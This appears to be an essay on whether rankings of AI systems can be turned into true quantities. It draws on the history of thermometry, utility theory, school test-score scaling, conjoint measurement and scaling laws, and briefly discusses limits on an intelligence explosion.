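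Extrapolating accelerating growth can fail even when people agree on how to measure the quantity, as they do with population. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated its accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

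Ord isn't sure anyone working on these models expects intelligence to become infinite. The models can still be useful if they fit part of the rise, just as an exponential fits the early growth of bacteria in a dish. He lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information on some subjects. An explosion could also stop well before any of these limits because of a weakness in the system that began it.

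If an intelligence explosion stops at some system while better ones remain possible, that system is the ceiling on every scale that keeps the ranking. The choice of scale affects how far the ceiling is above human intelligence, but not what a system at the ceiling could do.

Progress could also become dangerously fast without growing faster than exponentially. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring the systems that human researchers would have needed a decade to build. That speed-up, like a lag measured in months, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

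## How temperature, utility and school test scores got their spacing

At first, people could tell which of two things was hotter, but not by how much. Physicists eventually found a way to measure the difference, and economists and school testers have tried to do the same for utility and ability, with less success. Turning the ranking of AI systems into a quantity requires the kind of extra facts that all three groups looked for.

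### Thermometers that disagreed

Eighteenth-century instrument makers marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal degrees. But Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, summarising a history by the philosopher Hasok Chang, reports that in the 1770s the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then stayed liquid up to 112.2°C. Scientists found that the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, was a more reliable fixed point than the water.

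Thermometers that agreed at both fixed points still gave different readings between those points. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book, compares three liquids.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three liquids give the same ranking of temperatures, except just above freezing, where water contracts as it warms. But the rises from the second row to the third and from the third to the fourth are equal on the mercury thermometer, while on the water thermometer they are 21 and 31 degrees. To find out which liquid expands evenly, you would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which you could learn only from a thermometer you already trusted.

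De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a mixture halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was nearly right. However, he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and checking it would again have required a reliable thermometer.

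In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed, since when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers passed, because changing the density of the air inside them altered their readings by only about 0.3 degrees.

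Regnault's test identified the most consistent instrument, but it couldn't show how to space the degrees. If two thermometers give the same reading, squaring both readings still leaves them equal. The ECI refits that left out some benchmarks have the same limitation.

### Two absolute scales

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called even the air thermometer's scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He based his own scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree so that a unit of heat passing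 through such an engine from T to T − 1 produces the same amount of work at every T.

By 1854 he had accepted James Joule's view that engines turn some of the heat into work, and he chose a different definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at one temperature and gives out heat Q₂ at another, then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300 is working between temperatures in the ratio 4 to 3.

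The two definitions produce different spacings. The slides on Thomson in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* compare each scale with the air thermometer. The 1854 temperatures below are measured from the freezing point of water.

| Air thermometer | 1848 scale | 1854 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 180.4 | 200.2 |
| about −273 | infinitely far down | absolute zero |

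The 1848 scale is essentially the logarithm of the 1854 scale. On the 1854 scale, a perfect engine working across a small interval dT turns a fraction dT/T of its heat into work. The 1848 definition requires this fraction to be the same for every degree, so each one-degree step multiplies T by the same factor. Calculating the logarithm directly gives 176 where the table has 180.4, which Thomson obtained from incomplete data on steam.

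So one physical law supported two absolute scales. The 1848 scale is logarithmic in the 1854 one, as Elo is in Bradley–Terry strength. Thomson called the assumption behind the 1854 scale "more convenient". That scale makes other laws simpler. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed container is nearly proportional to temperature on the 1854 scale but rises exponentially on the 1848 one. The 1854 scale also agrees with the air thermometer to within half a degree up to 300 degrees.

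Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, and used the results to correct gas thermometers. Their successors used a correction formula that contained the temperature they were trying to find. They could put in the uncorrected reading, recalibrate the thermometer, and repeat the calculation with the better value. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists start from a standard they can't fully justify and use it to build a better one.

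### Choices between gambles

By the 1930s many economists held that utility, the value a person places on something, could only rank that person's options. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 predict the same choices as 100, 2 and 1.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found the spacing between a person's preferences by adding gambles to the choices. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can set the utility of tea at 1 and water at 0. She then chooses between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability p and water otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7, and the step from water to coffee is more than twice the step from coffee to tea.

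This works if her choices meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- Whenever one option lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when someone mixes the same chance of the same third outcome into both.

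Her choices between gambles can then be correctly predicted by averaging utilities, and only an affine transformation of those utilities preserves the predictions. For example, squaring the utilities lowers coffee from 0.7 to 0.49 but leaves tea at 1 and water at 0. The squared numbers predict that she will give up coffee for a 60% chance of tea, but she would actually keep the coffee.

People often break the last condition, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second implies the opposite, so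 no set of utilities fits both.

Even when a person's choices are consistent, her utilities may not measure how satisfied she would be. Suppose she is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that $40 has half the utility of $100. The first $40 might please her as much as the next $60 would. Or every dollar might please her equally, but she dislikes risk. Her choices would be the same in both cases. To interpret utility as an amount of satisfaction, we have to assume that she always maximises her average satisfaction.

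### The gap between black and white pupils

School testers want to measure how much pupils learn from year to year, but six-year-olds and nine-year-olds can't usefully take the same test. Test publishers therefore put some of the same questions into the tests for neighbouring grades and use a statistical model to place all the pupils on one scale, much as Epoch AI links old benchmarks to new ones. The resulting scale depends on the method. In the 1980s American researchers found that scales built by assuming a bell curve of ability in each grade tended to show pupils' scores spreading out as they got older, while scales built with item response theory tended to show them bunching together.

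Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, tested how much the spacing of test scores matters for a well-known finding. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had reported that black children in the United States start kindergarten only modestly behind white children in reading but are much further behind by third grade, at about age nine.

A simple example shows why the scale might matter. Children learn three skills in a fixed order. At first, two black children have zero and two skills, and two white children have one and two. A year later, each child has learned one more. The groups differed only in the first skill at the start and differ only in the second now, so the gap has grown if the second skill counts for more than the first and shrunk if it counts for less.

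Bond and Lang then used reading scores from two national surveys. One, the ECLS-K, provided scores for 11,414 children who started kindergarten in 1998. In the other, about 2,800 children in each grade took a reading test called the PIAT. Bond and Lang measured the gap as the average white score minus the average black score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores in that grade.

Next, they searched by computer for the order-preserving scales on which the gap grew the most and the least. The PIAT has few possible scores, so they could adjust every step between neighbouring scores separately. For the ECLS-K they used a flexible curve that always rises. They also found the scales on which ECLS-K scores correlated most strongly with the third-grade test and PIAT scores with an earlier vocabulary test.

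| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K, published scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| ECLS-K, strongest correlation | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |
| PIAT, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
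| PIAT, strongest correlation | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

The extreme scales are hard to believe. On the PIAT, they put large jumps between groups of nearly equal scores. Bond and Lang reply that children may learn to read in a few large steps, and that incomes and wealth in the United States are also very unevenly spread.

The scales chosen to correlate most strongly with another test are better evidence, because it is reasonable to expect a score to predict results on another test. On such a scale, the PIAT gap shrinks slightly instead of more than doubling. However, about 18% of the third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, and the vocabulary test can't be used to determine the spacing of those scores.

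The results vary so widely partly because the two grades' scores hardly overlap. About 95% of the children entering kindergarten in the ECLS-K scored below the lowest third-grade score, so a relabelling could stretch one grade's scores with little effect on the other's. The record-setting non-reasoning and reasoning models overlap almost as little on the ECI.

The mix of questions on a test can also affect the measured gap. In *Changes in the Black-White test score gap in the elementary school grades*, Koretz and Kim (2007) looked for questions that were unusually hard for black children compared with white children of similar overall ability. With some exceptions, these questions tended to cover material taught more in school, such as arithmetic. The measured gap could therefore grow if later tests contain more of that material.

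One remedy is to tie the scores to something outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the black-white gap was large but roughly constant across the grades. Tying scores to an outcome gives the numbers a clear meaning, but the choice of outcome still affects the spacing. In their first paper, Bond and Lang note that tying scores to wages produces a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages, and they call the choice "essentially a welfare judgment".

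### Ranking the gaps

In measurement theory, one way to turn a ranking into a quantity is to also rank the gaps between the items. The main condition is that gaps combine consistently. Suppose A, B and C are three successive systems from one company, and D, E and F are three from another. If the step from A to B is larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C must be larger than the step from D to F. If people's judgments break this rule, no numbers can represent them.

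If there are only a few systems, ranking the gaps between them gives the hyperordinal scale, on which scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 could equally be 1, 2, 5, 15. An interval scale also requires enough systems to mark off copies of a small gap inside a larger one, and a finite number of copies must cover the larger gap. We can then measure the larger gap by counting the copies.

Lewis thinks people can roughly rank some gaps in qualities that have no precise scale. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. Whether people can do this for AI is less clear. Many people's impressions of the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 conflict with the ECI. Researchers could ask people to compare many pairs of gaps, then check whether each person's answers are consistent and whether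 people agree with each other. Even then, they would only have measured how large people think the gaps are.

### Two factors that trade off

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to get a spacing without asking anyone to compare gaps. Their method, *conjoint measurement*, needs two factors that together determine an order.

Suppose a model's performance depends on its size and the amount of training data, and we know only which combinations perform better. A medium model with little data performs exactly as well as a small model with a moderate amount. A large model with little data performs exactly as well as a medium model with a moderate amount. Going from small to medium therefore makes up for the same shortage of data as going from medium to large. The method counts these two steps in size as equal, although nobody has measured a difference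 in performance.

For this to work, the contributions of the two factors must add up. Let f be the contribution of size and g the contribution of data. For any sizes a, b and c and any amounts of data x, y and z, if

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

then adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x)

This condition, called *double cancellation*, can be tested with rankings alone. If a ranking of real models satisfies the first two lines but not the third, no additive scale fits it. In an exam, the two factors would be a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty, as in the Rasch model. Perrier suggests that conjoint measurement might produce scales for AI systems that trade performance against efficiency, but doesn't test whether any systems meet the method's conditions.

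Even a successful test wouldn't settle whether to use a scale or its exponential. If f + g gives the right order, so does its exponential, e^f × e^g. Similarly, rankings of gaps that fit differences in a quantity also fit ratios of its exponential. If we insist on a simple rule such as adding or multiplying, conjoint measurement and ranked gaps can rule out many scales, but they give no basis for choosing between Elo and Bradley–Terry strength, or between the ECI and its exponential.

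### Could scaling laws replace Carnot's law?

*Scaling laws* are the closest thing AI research has to Carnot's law. They describe how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as developers increase its size and training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. The contributions of size and data add up, as conjoint measurement requires.

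Lewis calls these laws "pretty lawlike" and suggests that *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, might play a role like that of Carnot's engine. But the loss depends on which text researchers use to test the model, much as an early thermometer's reading depended on its liquid. Loss also measures only prediction, which is one part of what people mean by capability. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which can be measured on a ratio scale and correlates weakly with intelligence. Someone who reacts twice as fast still isn't twice as intelligent.

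### Michell's complaint about psychology

Michell argues that his own field, psychology, never established that the attributes it studies are quantities. In his view, whether ability is a quantity is a factual question that can be answered by testing conditions such as double cancellation. Psychologists instead adopted Stevens's definition, under which any assignment of numbers by a consistent rule counts as measurement. Michell has called psychometrics a "pathological" science because he believes it left the question untested and concealed that it had done so.

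Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychologists do test the assumption whenever they fit an item response model, because people's answers could contradict the model's predictions. They are right that a bad fit can count against a model, but Lord's relabelling shows that a good fit can't establish the spacing. Another reply is that luck and careless mistakes would occasionally make real answers break double cancellation even if ability were a quantity. This is a real problem for Michell's tests, but psychologists should address it with better statistics rather than by assuming that ability is a quantity.

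The philosopher David Sherry has argued that the history of temperature is a better guide for psychology than the axioms of measurement theory. Physicists used temperature in their theories without first proving that it was a quantity. This is a strong argument against requiring psychologists to prove that ability is a quantity before they put numbers on it. But physicists also found laws that justified their numbers, and psychologists have nothing comparable for ability.

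Test-makers can also reply that their scores are useful even if the units aren't quite equal. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike, whom Bond and Lang quote, accepted this in 1966 for rough studies of how two things are related. But he warned that unequal units matter much more for "something as fragile as a change score", and measurements of AI progress are change scores.

### How far the thermometer comparison goes

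Lewis thinks AI measurement might turn out to resemble early thermometry. Thermometers had floors and ceilings too, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils. AI systems are also easier to study than people, because they don't tire, and researchers can reset them and repeat a test.

But he doesn't expect the same success with AI, because people disagree more about AI than about hot and cold, and benchmark designers keep adapting their tests to the newest systems. He adds that thermometer liquids all expand roughly evenly, while AI measures produce curves of quite different shapes.

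The difference in shapes is less serious than it seems, because the ECI and the time horizon are related in roughly the same way as Thomson's two absolute temperature scales, with one being approximately the logarithm of the other.

Lewis's stronger objection is that AI has very few fixed points. The French physicist Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers to measure the freezing point of mercury, and Granados Mateo reports that the results converged on about −40°C. AI researchers know of no similar event that occurs at the same level of capability in every system.

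Physicists also had about three centuries to improve their instruments. Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement* dates the first thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature without a numbered scale, to the late 1500s. Practical thermometers and the thermodynamic scale converged only in the late 1880s and early 1900s.
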